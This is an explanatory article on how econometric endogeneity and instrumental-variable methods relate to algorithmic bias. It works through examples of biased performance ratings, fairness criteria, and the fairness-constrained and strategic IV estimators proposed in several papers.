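# Endogeneity and algorithmic bias when a sensitive variable is correlated with the prediction error

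## Regression errors, endogeneity and unfair predictions

In econometrics, endogeneity is a correlation between an explanatory variable and the model's error term, the part of the outcome that the assumed relationship leaves unexplained. This correlation makes ordinary regression estimates misleading, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1920s, usually to learn how one thing affects another, such as how price affects the quantity sold.

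Algorithmic bias is a newer subject than endogeneity. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers rank people by scores that a computer derives from personal data, and the errors in these scores can depend on who the person is. A score might be too low for women, for example, or too high for the poor. Over roughly the past dozen years, several researchers, some of them econometricians, have described this problem in terms of endogeneity. They consider a score unfair if its errors correlate with a sensitive variable, which is a characteristic such as race, gender, age or wealth that should not wrongly influence the prediction. This approach is appealing because econometricians have spent a century developing methods for errors that correlate with something they should not. Whether those methods apply to algorithmic bias depends on what "error" means. The word has at least four meanings here,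 and an analyst can compute only two of them from a model's training data.

### Regression and its error term

A regression describes how an outcome varies with one or more explanatory variables, or regressors. Take monthly pay as the outcome Y and years of education as the regressor X. An analyst who supposes that the relationship is a straight line writes

Y = a + bX + U.

Here a is the intercept, b is the slope (the extra pay that goes with one more year of education) and U is the error term. U contains everything else that affects pay, such as ambition, luck, the local labour market or an employer's prejudice. Nobody observes U, because nobody knows the true a and b. To allow for a relationship that isn't a straight line, the model can be written as Y = φ(X) + U, where φ is the function that links the regressors to the outcome.

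The standard way to estimate a and b is ordinary least squares, which picks the line that makes the sum of the squared distances between actual and fitted pay as small as possible. For the resulting slope to be right on average, the regressor must carry no information about the error term:

E[U | X] = 0.

Exogeneity means that the error term U averages zero among people with the same value of X, and endogeneity is the failure of this condition. With one regressor and an intercept, the least squares slope converges to b + Cov(X, U) / Var(X) as the sample grows, where b is the true coefficient. Suppose a year of education raises earnings by 60 euros a month, and people with one more year also earn, on average, 40 euros more because they are more ambitious. Least squares then gives about 100 euros in a large sample. Adding more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 40-euro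 bias.

William Greene's textbook chapter *Endogeneity and Instrumental Variable Estimation* shows that a single endogenous regressor generally distorts the estimated coefficients on all the others too, an effect called smearing. So if gender correlates with the error term in a pay regression, the coefficient on education may also be biased.

### Where the correlation comes from

Greene lists many settings that produce endogeneity. Four sources matter for what follows.

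An omitted variable affects the outcome and correlates with the inputs in a model, but the analyst leaves it out. For example, demand for petrol depends on its price and on people's income. If the analyst leaves income out, it becomes part of the error term. Price and income move together over the years, so price then correlates with the error, and the estimated effect of price is partly an effect of income.

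Measurement error in a regressor is a less obvious source of bias. Education is hard to measure, so researchers use recorded years of schooling, which equal education plus some noise. When recorded schooling replaces education in the equation, the noise enters the error term with a minus sign, multiplied by b. Overstating a person's education therefore raises X and lowers the error. If the noise is random, the estimated slope shrinks towards zero in proportion to the noise's share of the variance of recorded schooling. If that share is one fifth, the least squares estimate is four fifths of the true slope.

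Random noise in the outcome is less serious because it only adds scatter. But if the error in the outcome depends on a regressor, it becomes part of U, and U is then correlated with that regressor. This kind of error is particularly important in algorithmic prediction because models are trained on recorded outcomes, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that measurement bias can affect the target variable as well as the inputs.

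Selection arises when people are in the data for a reason connected with the outcome. Greene's example is an American job training programme for disadvantaged youth, whose administrators, according to a 1991 study, tended to admit the best qualified applicants. These people would have earned more than others like them even without training, so their error terms tend to be high. That alone would only shift the intercept, but the reasons for admission are usually related to the regressors, so the size of the shift varies with people's characteristics. A lender's data are selected in a similar way when they include repayment records only for people who got a loan.

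Simultaneity means that the outcome and the regressor determine each other. Bruce Hansen's textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* uses a simple market to show how badly this can bias a regression. Supply follows Q = P + ε₁ and demand follows Q = 4 − P − ε₂, where Q is quantity, P is price and each ε is a shock of +1 or −1. The four combinations of shocks put price and quantity at (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Regressing quantity on price across these points gives a slope of 0, which matches neither the supply slope of 1 nor the demand slope of −1.

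### Instruments

The usual remedy for endogeneity is an instrument W, a variable that meets two conditions. Relevance requires that W correlate with the endogenous regressor after accounting for the other regressors. Exogeneity requires that W not correlate with the error term U, so that W can affect the outcome only through the endogenous regressor.

Distance from a college is the classic instrument for estimating the effect of education on pay. In an invented example, people who grew up near a college average 14 years of schooling and 2,060 euros a month, and people who grew up far from one average 13 years and 2,000 euros. In the first stage, the analyst predicts each person's schooling from distance alone, so every prediction is either 14 or 13 years. In the second stage, the analyst regresses pay on predicted schooling. The slope is (2,060 − 2,000) / (14 − 13) = 60 euros a month for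 each extra year of schooling. Ambition does not bias this estimate, provided that ambitious people are no more common near colleges than elsewhere.

The whole argument depends on that proviso. If families near colleges are also richer, and family wealth adds 30 euros to a child's later pay, half of the estimated 60 is spurious. If living nearby raised schooling by only a tenth of a year, the same 30 euros would add 300 to the slope, which is why econometricians worry about weak instruments. An analyst can check relevance in the data, but with a single instrument for a single endogenous regressor, they can't test exogeneity that way and have to argue for it.

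David Card made this comparison in 1995 with 3,010 American men surveyed in 1976, and Hansen reworks the figures. Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.074, or roughly 7 per cent more pay for each year of education. With college proximity as the instrument, the coefficient is 0.132. If ambition were biasing the least squares estimate, that estimate should have been too high. Measurement error in schooling would push it the other way, and there may be other sources of bias. The instrumental estimate is also much less precise, with a standard error of 0.049 rather than 0.004, so it is compatible with the least squares one. A good instrument corrects for endogeneity but makes the estimate less precise.

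Chalak and Hall, in *Endogeneity and Simultaneity*, trace the idea to Philip Wright's 1928 book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. Wright saw that weather shifts the supply of a crop but not the demand for it, and so reveals the demand curve. Econometricians seem largely to have ignored this until others rediscovered the method in the 1940s.

### How the idea reached fairness

Early fairness research borrowed only modestly from econometrics. Calders and colleagues (2013) fitted linear regressions under the constraint that groups have equal mean predictions or balanced residuals, and described their study as the first of its kind. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) used omitted variables to explain why deleting a sensitive column does not make a model fair. In its example, salary should depend only on education, but prejudice makes it depend on ethnicity too, and ethnicity is correlated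 with education. If a data scientist drops ethnicity and regresses salary on education, the education coefficient absorbs part of the effect of prejudice.

Centorrino, Florens and Loubes (2022), in *Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation*, apply the econometric treatment of endogeneity, including instrumental variables, to fair prediction. Their outcome Y might be the test results of past applicants to a university. The regressors include a sensitive variable S, which could be whether the applicant went to a private or a public school. Families choose schools for reasons that the analyst does not observe, so S is endogenous. An unbiased estimate of φ would not be enough, because private schooling may truly raise test scores and the university may still not want to reward it. They therefore add a separate fairness constraint on φ.

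Brotto, Loubes and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, go further and equate algorithmic bias with endogeneity. They write the same equation as Centorrino and colleagues, Y = φ(X) + U, but every term has a different meaning. Their Y is the algorithm's own score, φ(X) is the score the person would have received from an unbiased model, and U is the bias, so φ is fair by definition. For Centorrino and colleagues, Y is a human outcome and U is the part that the model cannot explain. Most of that part is not unfair, and it includes effects such as having a good day in an exam.

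Brotto and colleagues also state the conditions an instrument W must meet when φ can have any shape. Exogeneity becomes E[U | W] = 0. Relevance becomes stronger and requires that any function of X whose average is zero at every value of W is itself zero. Otherwise, two different "fair" scores would fit the data equally well.

Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, draw a similar list of sources from the study of causality. They analyse how confounding, selection, measurement and interaction can distort an estimate of discrimination. In one example, they imagine a hiring system suspected of favouring conservatives. Wealthier candidates tend to be more conservative and also have better degrees, so a raw comparison of hiring rates would appear to show a political preference even if the system had none. Bias here means an error in measuring discrimination, which can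 either overstate or hide it. This caution is useful because a correlation between S and an error can come from the auditor's data as easily as from the algorithm.

"Endogeneity" also has another meaning in work on fairness, which can cause confusion. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) uses "algorithmic endogeneity" for situations in which the data depend on the algorithm. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, so the share of each group with a given outcome depends partly on the system. Both usages are closely related to simultaneity, but neither refers to a correlation with an error term as such.

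### Four quantities called an error

Let Ŷ denote a model's prediction and Y the observed label, which is the recorded outcome used to train or test the model. T denotes the target outcome, which the prediction is meant to capture and the label may measure badly. For example, the label might be an employer's recorded rating of an employee's performance, and the target the quality of that employee's work.

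| Quantity | Definition | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Error term | Outcome minus the true relationship, Y − φ(X) | Nobody |
| Residual | Outcome minus the value fitted by an estimated regression | Anyone with the data and the regression |
| Prediction error against the observed label | Ŷ − Y | Anyone with predictions and labels |
| Prediction error against the target outcome | Ŷ − T | Only someone with a separate measurement of the target |

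By convention, a residual is the outcome minus the fitted value, while a prediction error is the prediction minus the outcome. A positive prediction error therefore means that the model's prediction for that person was too high. When the prediction comes from the same regression as the residual, the residual and the prediction error against the label differ only in sign.

The error term and the residual are easy to confuse because both describe what is left over. In Greene's chapter *Least Squares Regression*, the error term is the distance from the true line, which is unobserved, and the residual is the distance from the line the analyst fitted. When endogeneity tilts the fitted line away from the true one, the two differ systematically. Endogeneity is defined in terms of the error term, but an auditor testing for it has only the residuals.

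### Why clean residuals prove little

If a regression includes an intercept and S and is fitted by least squares, its residuals always average zero in each group, so the natural check of averaging them by group cannot reveal bias.

Let S be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose the regression minimises the sum over all employees of (Y − a − bX − cS)². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to a is zero, so the residuals of all employees add up to zero. The derivative with respect to c is also zero, so the sum of S times the residual is zero. Because S is 0 for men, this is the sum of the women's residuals. The women's residuals therefore add up to zero, and so do the men's. This holds whatever the outcomes are, even if they are random numbers or every rating of a woman reflects prejudice.

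In a hypothetical company with equal numbers of men and women, the true quality of work, which is the target outcome T, averages 50 out of 100 in both groups. Supervisors mark women down by 2 points, so the recorded ratings average 50 for men and 48 for women. In the relationship the company has in mind, gender doesn't affect the rating a person deserves. The error term around that relationship averages 0 for men and −2 for women, so it is correlated with gender, the sensitive variable S, which makes S endogenous. A least-squares regression of the ratings on an intercept and S gives an intercept of 50, a coefficient of −2 on being a woman, and residuals that average zero in both groups. These residuals are uncorrelated with S because the coefficient now includes the supervisors' 2-point markdown.

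Hansen points out that endogeneity "cannot happen" if the coefficient is defined as that of the best-fitting line, because the errors around that line are uncorrelated with the regressors by construction. Endogeneity exists only relative to some other relationship, which the analyst cares about for reasons other than fit. In the company's case, that relationship is the rating a person deserves. So anyone who says that a score suffers from endogeneity has already taken a view on what the score should have been.

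The residual check is informative in some cases. If the regression leaves S out, average residuals can differ between groups, and a difference shows that the model misses something about the recorded outcomes of one of them. The check is also informative on new data or for a model fitted by another method, because the arithmetic no longer forces the average residuals to be zero. But all these checks compare predictions with the recorded label. New ratings by the same supervisors carry the same 2-point penalty, so a model that has learned the penalty will look accurate on them.

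### From covariance to a gap between groups

When S has two values, a correlation between S and an error is just a difference between two averages. Let e be any of the four errors, p the share of people with S = 1, and m₁ and m₀ the mean error in the groups with S = 1 and S = 0. Because S is zero outside the S = 1 group, the average of S times e is p·m₁. The average of e over everyone is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

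Cov(S, e) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

When e is a prediction error, the last bracket is the group error gap, which is the mean prediction error in one group minus the mean in the other. The covariance is zero exactly when this gap is zero, so checking the econometrician's condition is equivalent to comparing the groups' average errors, as an auditor does.

The gap is a better measure of harm to report than the covariance, though, because the covariance shrinks with the size of the smaller group. A gap of −2 gives a covariance of −0.5 when the groups are equal in size. If the disadvantaged group is 5 per cent of the population, the same gap gives 0.05 × 0.95 × (−2), or about −0.1, although each member of the group is just as badly off.

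For a continuous S, such as age or wealth, the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose a score is 1 point too high for people aged 30 and 70 and 2 points too low for people aged 50, with equal numbers at each age. The covariance between age and error is zero, but the score still disadvantages the middle-aged. Strict exogeneity, E[U | X] = 0, rules out this pattern, while zero correlation does not. Brotto and colleagues use the strict condition.

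### Splitting the error

The prediction error against the target divides into a part that an auditor can usually compute and a part that the auditor usually cannot:

Ŷ − T = (Ŷ − Y) + (Y − T).

This is an identity because Y cancels. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the identity also holds for gaps in average error between groups. The gap measured against the target equals the gap measured against the label plus the difference between groups in the label's average deviation from the target.

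In the company with the biased supervisors, the regression predicts 50 for men and 48 for women, so the gap against the label is 0. The label is 2 points below the target for women and 0 points below it for men, so the label-minus-target gap is −2. The true gap is therefore 0 + (−2) = −2. With groups of equal size, the covariance between S and the prediction error against the target is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. The company can calculate only the covariance between S and the prediction error against the label, which is zero.

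A fair model can also appear unfair. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) discusses balanced residuals, a measure that requires overprediction and underprediction to cancel out within each group. Žliobaitė objects that a model which predicts the favoured group's mean for everybody treats everyone alike, yet fails this measure if the recorded data contain discrimination. In the company's figures, such a model predicts 50 for all. Its predictions for women are 2 points too high against the labels, a gap of +2. Adding the label-minus-target gap of −2 gives a true gap of 0. The model therefore fails on the recorded data even though it ignores the supervisors' prejudice, while a model that reproduces that prejudice passes.

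The missing term, Y − T, has to come from another source. The company could ask trained assessors to rate a sample of the work again without telling them the employees' gender. This is feasible but may not be decisive. If the difference between the old and new ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points across employees, then with 200 men and 200 women in the sample, the estimated gender gap in that difference has a standard error of 1 point, so a penalty of 2 points is only just detectable. The assessors may also be prejudiced, in which case Y minus their rating is not Y − T.

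Better measurement cannot remove historical bias, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* distinguishes from measurement bias. In historical bias, a relevant variable really does depend on a sensitive characteristic, although in principle it should not. Suppose that the company had given women less training for years, and that their work was 2 points worse as a result. Then T itself averages 48 for women. A prediction of 48 has no error against either the label or the target, so both terms of the split are zero. One may still object to the prediction, but the objection now concerns whether a fair score should predict the work as it is or as it would have been with equal training.

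### What a zero gap leaves open

Computer scientists have mostly defined fairness without reference to endogeneity. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) sets out the main criteria. Statistical parity requires that scores or decisions have the same distribution in every group. Centorrino and colleagues use a weaker form, which requires only equal averages. Equal error rates, also called equality of odds, require that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group, so that false positive and false negative rates are the same across groups. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, and its stricter form also requires that this frequency equal the score.

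Strict calibration implies a group error gap of zero against the label. If the outcome is as frequent as the score in each group at every score, the errors average out within each group. The converse fails, and a zero gap does not secure equal error rates either. Consider a yes-or-no prediction, coded 1 or 0, for two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 50 |
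| People whom the model predicts to have it | 50 | 50 |
| False positives | 5 | 20 |
| False negatives | 5 | 20 |
| Mean prediction error | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

A false positive counts as an error of +1 and a false negative as −1, so they cancel in the average. The group error gap is zero, S is uncorrelated with the prediction error, and statistical parity holds. Yet the model is wrong four times as often about group B. Calibration also fails, because 90 per cent of people with a positive prediction in group A have the outcome, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Covariance with S detects only errors that are mostly in one direction, so it misses a model that is simply worse at distinguishing between members of one group.

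Equal error rates do not guarantee a zero gap. If both error rates stay at 10 per cent in both groups but only 20 people in group B have the outcome, the model makes 8 false positives and 2 false negatives in group B. The mean prediction error is then +0.06 in group B and 0 in group A. Positive predictions are also correct less often in group B (18 of 26) than in group A (45 of 50). This example illustrates a result that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) reached independently. As *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* summarises it, equal error rates and calibration-type conditions cannot both hold when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, except in degenerate cases.

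An auditor who requires zero correlation between S and the prediction error has therefore chosen the calibration family of criteria over the others, perhaps without realizing it. Every criterion except statistical parity, which uses only predictions, compares the prediction with an outcome, and in practice that outcome is the label. At the company with the biased supervisors, a model could satisfy equal error rates or strict calibration exactly, measured against the ratings, while still applying the 2-point penalty to every woman it scored.

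## Estimating a fair score with instrumental variables

Centorrino and colleagues use an instrument to correct for endogenous inputs and a separate constraint to make the resulting score fair. They split the regressors into the sensitive variable S and the person's other characteristics Z, so their model becomes

Y = φ(Z, S) + U,

where Y is a past outcome such as a test result and φ is the score function. Either Z or S, or both, may be correlated with the error term U.

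### Recovering the score function

The instrument W satisfies E[U | W] = 0. Averaging both sides of the model over people with the same value of W therefore removes the error term:

E[Y | W] = E[φ(Z, S) | W].

The left side is the average outcome at each value of W, which the analyst can estimate from data. The right side is the average of an unknown function φ at each value of W, and the analyst looks for the φ whose averages match those on the left. Econometricians call this nonparametric instrumental regression because the analyst does not assume that φ is a straight line or has any other fixed shape. In the college example, W had only two values, near and far, so there were only two averages to match. Two averages are enough to determine the intercept and slope of a line, but not the shape of a curve. A continuous instrument gives an average to match at every value it takes.

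Even then the equation is hard to solve, because averaging hides detail. Suppose φ has a ripple that adds 1 point to the score at some values of Z and subtracts 1 point at neighbouring values. People with the same W have many different values of Z, so the ups and downs almost cancel, and the average outcome might move by only 0.01. An analyst whose estimate of the average outcome is off by 0.01 can therefore infer a 1-point ripple that doesn't exist. Finer ripples cancel more completely, so the same small error in the average can produce an arbitrarily large error in φ. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Misspecification* (2019) calls this problem ill-posed, meaning that the operation that recovers φ from the averages is discontinuous everywhere.

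The usual remedy is a penalty on large functions, known as Tikhonov regularisation. Let r be the averages E[Y | W] and K the operation of averaging a function over people with the same W. The analyst chooses φ to minimise

‖r − Kφ‖² + α‖φ‖².

The first term measures how badly the averages fit, the second measures how large φ is, and α sets the weight of the penalty. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) attributes this estimator to earlier work by Florens, one of the three economists and statisticians who made the fairness proposal, and by Darolles and colleagues. If averaging multiplies some feature of φ by λ, the penalised solution keeps a share λ²/(λ² + α) of it. With α = 0.01, a broad feature that averaging halves keeps 96 per cent of its height. The spurious ripple, which averaging shrinks to a hundredth of its height, falls from 1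 point to about 0.01. The penalty shrinks a genuine ripple of the same kind just as much, which introduces a bias of its own. The analyst therefore has to reduce α gradually as the sample grows.

### Fairness as a linear condition

Centorrino and colleagues express their fairness constraint as Fφ = 0, where F is a linear operator that converts a score function into a measure of its unfairness. They use two versions:

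- **Equal averages.** E[φ(Z, S) | S = s] is the same for every value s. This is the weaker form of statistical parity.
- **No dependence on S.** Changing S while holding Z fixed leaves the score unchanged.

Both conditions are linear, so sums and multiples of fair functions are also fair, which keeps the mathematics manageable. A condition requiring equal distributions of scores would not be linear, and a condition on the final decision generally would not be either. A university that meets the first condition can still admit the groups at different rates, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the cutoff.

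The linear case shows what the conditions do. Let φ = βZ + γS with β = 2 and γ = 1, measure Z and S as deviations from their means, and suppose E[Z | S] = 0.5S. One more unit of S then raises the average score by 0.5β + γ = 2 points, half of them directly and half through Z. Equal averages require 0.5β + γ = 0. To find the closest pair of weights that meets this condition, the analyst subtracts a multiple of (0.5, 1), the direction in which the unfairness rises fastest. The multiple is 2/(0.5² + 1²) = 1.6, and the new weights are

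2 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 on Z, and 1 − 1.6 × 1 = −0.6 on S.

The averages are now equal, since 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.6 = 0. But S has a weight of −0.6, so if two applicants have the same Z and one has an S one unit higher, that applicant scores 0.6 lower. American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer bases a decision on a trait such as gender, from disparate impact, in which one gender fares worse under the procedure. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, point out that remedying disparate impact may require disparate treatment, and the negative weight on S is a small example.

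If the score must not depend on S, people with the same Z get the same score, but average scores can still differ across values of S. A score of 2Z still rises by 1 point on average for each unit of S. Centorrino and colleagues give the example of private-school pupils who come from richer families. If income raises the score, a university that ignores school type still favours these pupils through their parents' income.

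The closest fair score also depends on how one measures distance. The calculation above measures the distance between weights, as in Centorrino and colleagues' linear example. If one instead measures the average squared difference between people's scores, the closest score with equal averages is 2Z − S, which keeps the full weight on Z and subtracts each group's average. An earlier method, from Komiyama and Shimao's *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (2017), gives the same score when there is no endogeneity. They regress each input on S and train the model on the residual (here Z − 0.5S). They took the idea from two-stage least squares, but that method keeps the part of the input that the instrument explains, whereas theirs discards the part that S explains. Their method removes differences between group averages but does not correct for correlation with the error term.

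### Three ways to impose the condition

Centorrino and colleagues compare three methods. The analyst can estimate φ first and then project it onto the set of fair functions, as in the calculation above. Alternatively, the analyst can search only among fair functions for the one whose averages best match r. Or the analyst can add a penalty for unfairness and minimise

‖r − Kφ‖² + α‖φ‖² + ρ‖Fφ‖²,

where ρ sets how much fairness counts. One might expect projection and constrained solving to agree, but in general they do not.

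To see why, add two uncorrelated instruments to the linear example, each with variance 1. Suppose Z has a covariance of 1 with the first instrument and 0 with the second, and S has a covariance of 0.5 with each. The outcome then has a covariance of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 with the first instrument and 0.5 with the second. Without a fairness condition, the analyst solves b + 0.5c = 2.5 and 0.5c = 0.5 for the weights b on Z and c on S, and recovers the true values of 2 and 1.

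Now require no dependence on S, so that c = 0. Orthogonal projection deletes the weight on S and leaves the weight on Z at β = 2. Constrained solving sets c to zero first and then looks for the b that best matches the covariances. It minimises (2.5 − b)² + 0.5², which gives b = 2.5. The general formula is β + Aγ, where A is the slope from regressing the part of S that the instruments predict on the part of Z that they predict. Here A = 0.5. The derivation takes one step: the analyst is fitting β times the predicted Z plus γ times the predicted S using the predicted Z alone, and least squares replaces the predicted S with A times the predicted Z. The two methods agree only if Aγ is zero. (Centorrino and colleagues' preprint prints β + Aγ as the result of the projection. But its projection matrix simply sets the weight on S to zero, so the projection leaves β unchanged.)

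Constrained solving thus moves part of the effect of S onto Z. It amounts to leaving S out of the second stage of the regression, which makes S an omitted variable. The same problem arises when doctors drop race from a medical formula. The resulting score fits past outcomes better than the projected score because it uses Z as a proxy for S. However, average scores then differ by 1.25 points per unit of S, compared with 1 point under projection. A university that chose "no dependence on S" to stop rewarding S would presumably prefer the projection.

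The table gives each method's weights on Z and S, with α set to zero because a linear model with two coefficients does not need it.

| Method | Equal averages | No dependence on S |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Estimate, then project | 1.2 and −0.6 | 2 and 0 |
| Solve under the constraint | 2.8 and −1.4 | 2.5 and 0 |
| Penalise unfairness, ρ = 1 | 2.57 and −0.71 | 2.4 and 0.2 |

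Under equal averages, both fully fair scores are multiples of Z − 0.5S, so they rank applicants identically. A university that admits the top hundred applicants would admit the same people with either score, but a lender that sets interest rates from the score would charge different rates, because one score is more than twice as spread out as the other. With several inputs, the rankings can also differ.

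With the penalty at ρ = 1, the average score still rises by 0.57 points per unit of S, down from 2. As ρ increases, the weights approach the constrained solution, 2.8 and −1.4. Centorrino and colleagues prove that this convergence holds in general. An institution that raises the fairness penalty over time will therefore approach the constrained solution, not the fair projection of its original score.

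They call the squared distance between the true function and its fair projection the price of fairness. It does not measure money or harm. In the example, the price is 0.8² + 1.6² = 3.2 for equal averages and 1 for no dependence on S. It is zero only if the true function is already fair. In the book-chapter version, *Fairness in Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2022), Centorrino, Florens and Loubes present the penalty as a compromise for policymakers who face costs in departing from the status quo. To choose ρ, they minimise the sum of the distance from the unconstrained estimate and a constant times the remaining unfairness. The constant expresses how much the decision maker cares about fairness, so it cannot be estimated from data.

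### A simulation in which the truth is unfair

Centorrino and colleagues try the methods on 1,000 simulated people. S is either 0 or 1, Z lies between −1 and 1, and the true function is

φ(Z, S) = φ₀(Z) + φ₁(Z)S, with φ₀ = 3Z² and φ₁ = 1 − 5Z³.

They build Z partly from the error term, which makes Z endogenous, and provide an instrument for it. They draw S independently of the error term, so S is exogenous. Yet the true function depends heavily on S. Being in the group with S = 1 adds 6 points to the expected outcome when Z is −1, adds 1 point when Z is 0 and subtracts 4 when Z is 1.

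The error term here is uncorrelated with S, and all the unfairness is in φ. An instrument that removes the endogeneity of Z only gives a more accurate estimate of this unfair function. Changing the function requires a separate condition, Fφ = 0. Conversely, imposing that condition on an ordinary regression with endogenous inputs can produce a score that is fair by the chosen definition but wrong about what Z contributes.

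With fairness defined as equal averages, constrained solving made the two groups' score distributions very similar. Projection equalised the averages but left the distributions substantially different, because it lowered the scores of people with S = 1 and a low Z to offset high scores elsewhere in their group. The penalty gave results between the observed data and the constrained solution. With fairness defined as no dependence on S, projection seemed to do best, but Centorrino and colleagues suspect this is because the two groups had similar values of Z, and they warn that it may not hold where the groups differ more. They compared scores within one artificial dataset and did not test how well the methods predict new outcomes.

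For prediction alone, using the instrument may even be a disadvantage. In the earlier schooling example, someone guessing a stranger's pay should use the least squares estimate of 100 euros a month for each year of education, because an extra year is also a sign of ambition. The instrumental variables estimate of 60 euros is useful to someone who wants to know what schooling itself adds, or who thinks applicants should get credit only for that. So choosing between the two regressions involves a judgment about what the score should reward.

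### Where an instrument could come from

One objection is that valid instruments are rare. Brotto and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the proposal, say that the necessary instrument is often unavailable, and they use a small sample of fair labels instead. For some sensitive variables, though, an instrument is at least conceivable. If a city awarded private-school places by lottery, the draw would affect which school a child attended but would be unrelated to the family's ambition.

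A valid instrument for race or gender is hard to imagine. It would have to shift a person's race and have no other connection with the outcome. Parents' race predicts a child's race, for example, but it is also related to family wealth, the neighbourhood and how other people treat the child.

A further difficulty arises if the error term contains the prejudice itself, as in Brotto and colleagues' equation, where U is the bias. In the company whose supervisors deduct 2 points from every woman's rating, a variable W might split employees into one group that is 60 per cent women and another that is 40 per cent women. The average deduction would then be 1.2 points in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so W would be correlated with the error term and fail the exogeneity condition. Any variable that predicts gender also predicts the deduction, so it fails the condition too.

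Centorrino and colleagues avoid this problem in estimation by treating gender or race as exogenous. They leave its whole effect in φ, including any effect of prejudice, and rely on the fairness condition to remove it. The analyst then needs instruments only for the other inputs, such as grades or test scores. Such instruments are more realistic to find, and institutions sometimes create them by accident, as courts do when they assign cases to judges at random.

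### Scoring rules as instruments

Institutions can also create instruments on purpose. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) show that a scoring rule can serve as an instrument if applicants know the rule and respond to it. They imagine a university with rolling admissions that changes the published weights on high-school grades and SAT scores from one applicant to the next.

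In round t, the university announces the weights θ. The applicant starts with baseline features b, such as the grades they would get without extra study, and puts in effort a. A matrix E describes how effort changes their features, so that x = b + Ea. Their later outcome, for example their college grade average, is

y = θ*·x + o,

where θ* contains the true effects of the features and o covers everything else. Family background affects b, E and o together, which makes x endogenous, and ordinary least squares gives the wrong θ*. The model assumes that applicants maximise their predicted outcome minus a cost of half the squared effort. The best choice is then a = Eᵀθ, so they work harder on whatever the university weights more heavily.

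The weights therefore shift the features and affect the outcome only through them. If the university chooses the weights without regard to applicants' backgrounds, they are also unrelated to o. With a single feature and E = 1, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 leads applicants to increase the feature by 0.2 on average. If their college grades then rise by 0.1, the effect of the feature is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Background does not distort this estimate, because applicants who face the higher weight have the same mix of backgrounds as those who face the lower one.

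Harris and colleagues prove that if the university draws the weights at random, the error in the estimated effects shrinks in proportion to 1/(σ²√T), where σ² is the variance of the weights and T is the number of rounds. Random weights might seem unfair to applicants, so they suggest small variations around a reasonable rule. But with a quarter of the variance, the university needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

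A test of the method used artificial data modelled on the records of 1,000 students. By design, high-school grades had an effect of 0.5 on college grades and the SAT had none, while disadvantaged applicants had lower starting scores, had lower baseline college grades and found it harder to improve. Ordinary least squares wrongly estimated that 100 more SAT points raise the college average by about 0.05. More data did not correct this error, but two-stage least squares converged on the true effects over 5,000 rounds. In *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, a plain-language account of the work, Harris (2021) cautions that the data are illustrative and support no conclusion about the use of the SAT in admissions.

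Harris and colleagues also prove that a rule with the true weights θ* is fair in the sense that it always gives similar people the same prediction. They consider two people similar if they have the same baseline on the features that affect the outcome and the same ability to improve those features. A rule that puts weight on an irrelevant feature can give similar people predictions that are arbitrarily far apart. If the SAT had no effect on college performance but the rule still gave it weight, an applicant who could afford coaching would have an advantage over an equally capable one who could not. The advantage grows with the square of the SAT's weight, because a higher weight encourages more coaching and also increases the reward for each extra point.

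This notion of fairness concerns pairs of individuals and does not equalize errors across groups. With the true weights, the prediction error is ŷ − y = ô − o, where ô is the average of o over all applicants. If disadvantaged students' baseline college grades are 0.2 lower because of obstacles at college, the rule overpredicts their grades by 0.2 relative to those of advantaged students. Background is then correlated with the prediction error even though the university has estimated every effect correctly. Ordinary least squares would narrow this gap by using the SAT as a proxy for background, which Harris and colleagues want to avoid. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes features that influence an outcome from features that predict it only because of an unobserved variable, but its goal is to find the classifier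 with the fewest errors after people adapt.

The method answers the objection about instruments only under fairly strict conditions. Harris and colleagues assume that rules and effects are linear, that applicants know the rule completely, and that they respond rationally with a quadratic cost of effort. They say that users must check the assumptions about applicants' behaviour in each setting before trusting the estimates. The instrument also fails if people respond to the rule by changing something that affects the outcome but that the institution does not observe. In car insurance, for example, a driver might respond to a new pricing rule by taking more care in ways the insurer cannot measure. The rule would then affect accidents other than through the variables the insurer observes.

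Selection is a more common problem, because a university sees college grades only for the students it admits. Raising the weight on the SAT changes who gets in, and therefore the backgrounds of the admitted students. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, prove that this makes the scoring rule an invalid instrument. They propose comparing two rounds in which one set of weights is a multiple of the other, say 0.2 and 0.4 in one round and 0.3 and 0.6 in the next. Applicants work harder under the larger weights, but their ranking stays the same, so a university that admits by rank takes the same kinds of people in both rounds. The difference in average outcomes then depends only on the difference in average features, and the university can estimate θ* from many such pairs of rounds.

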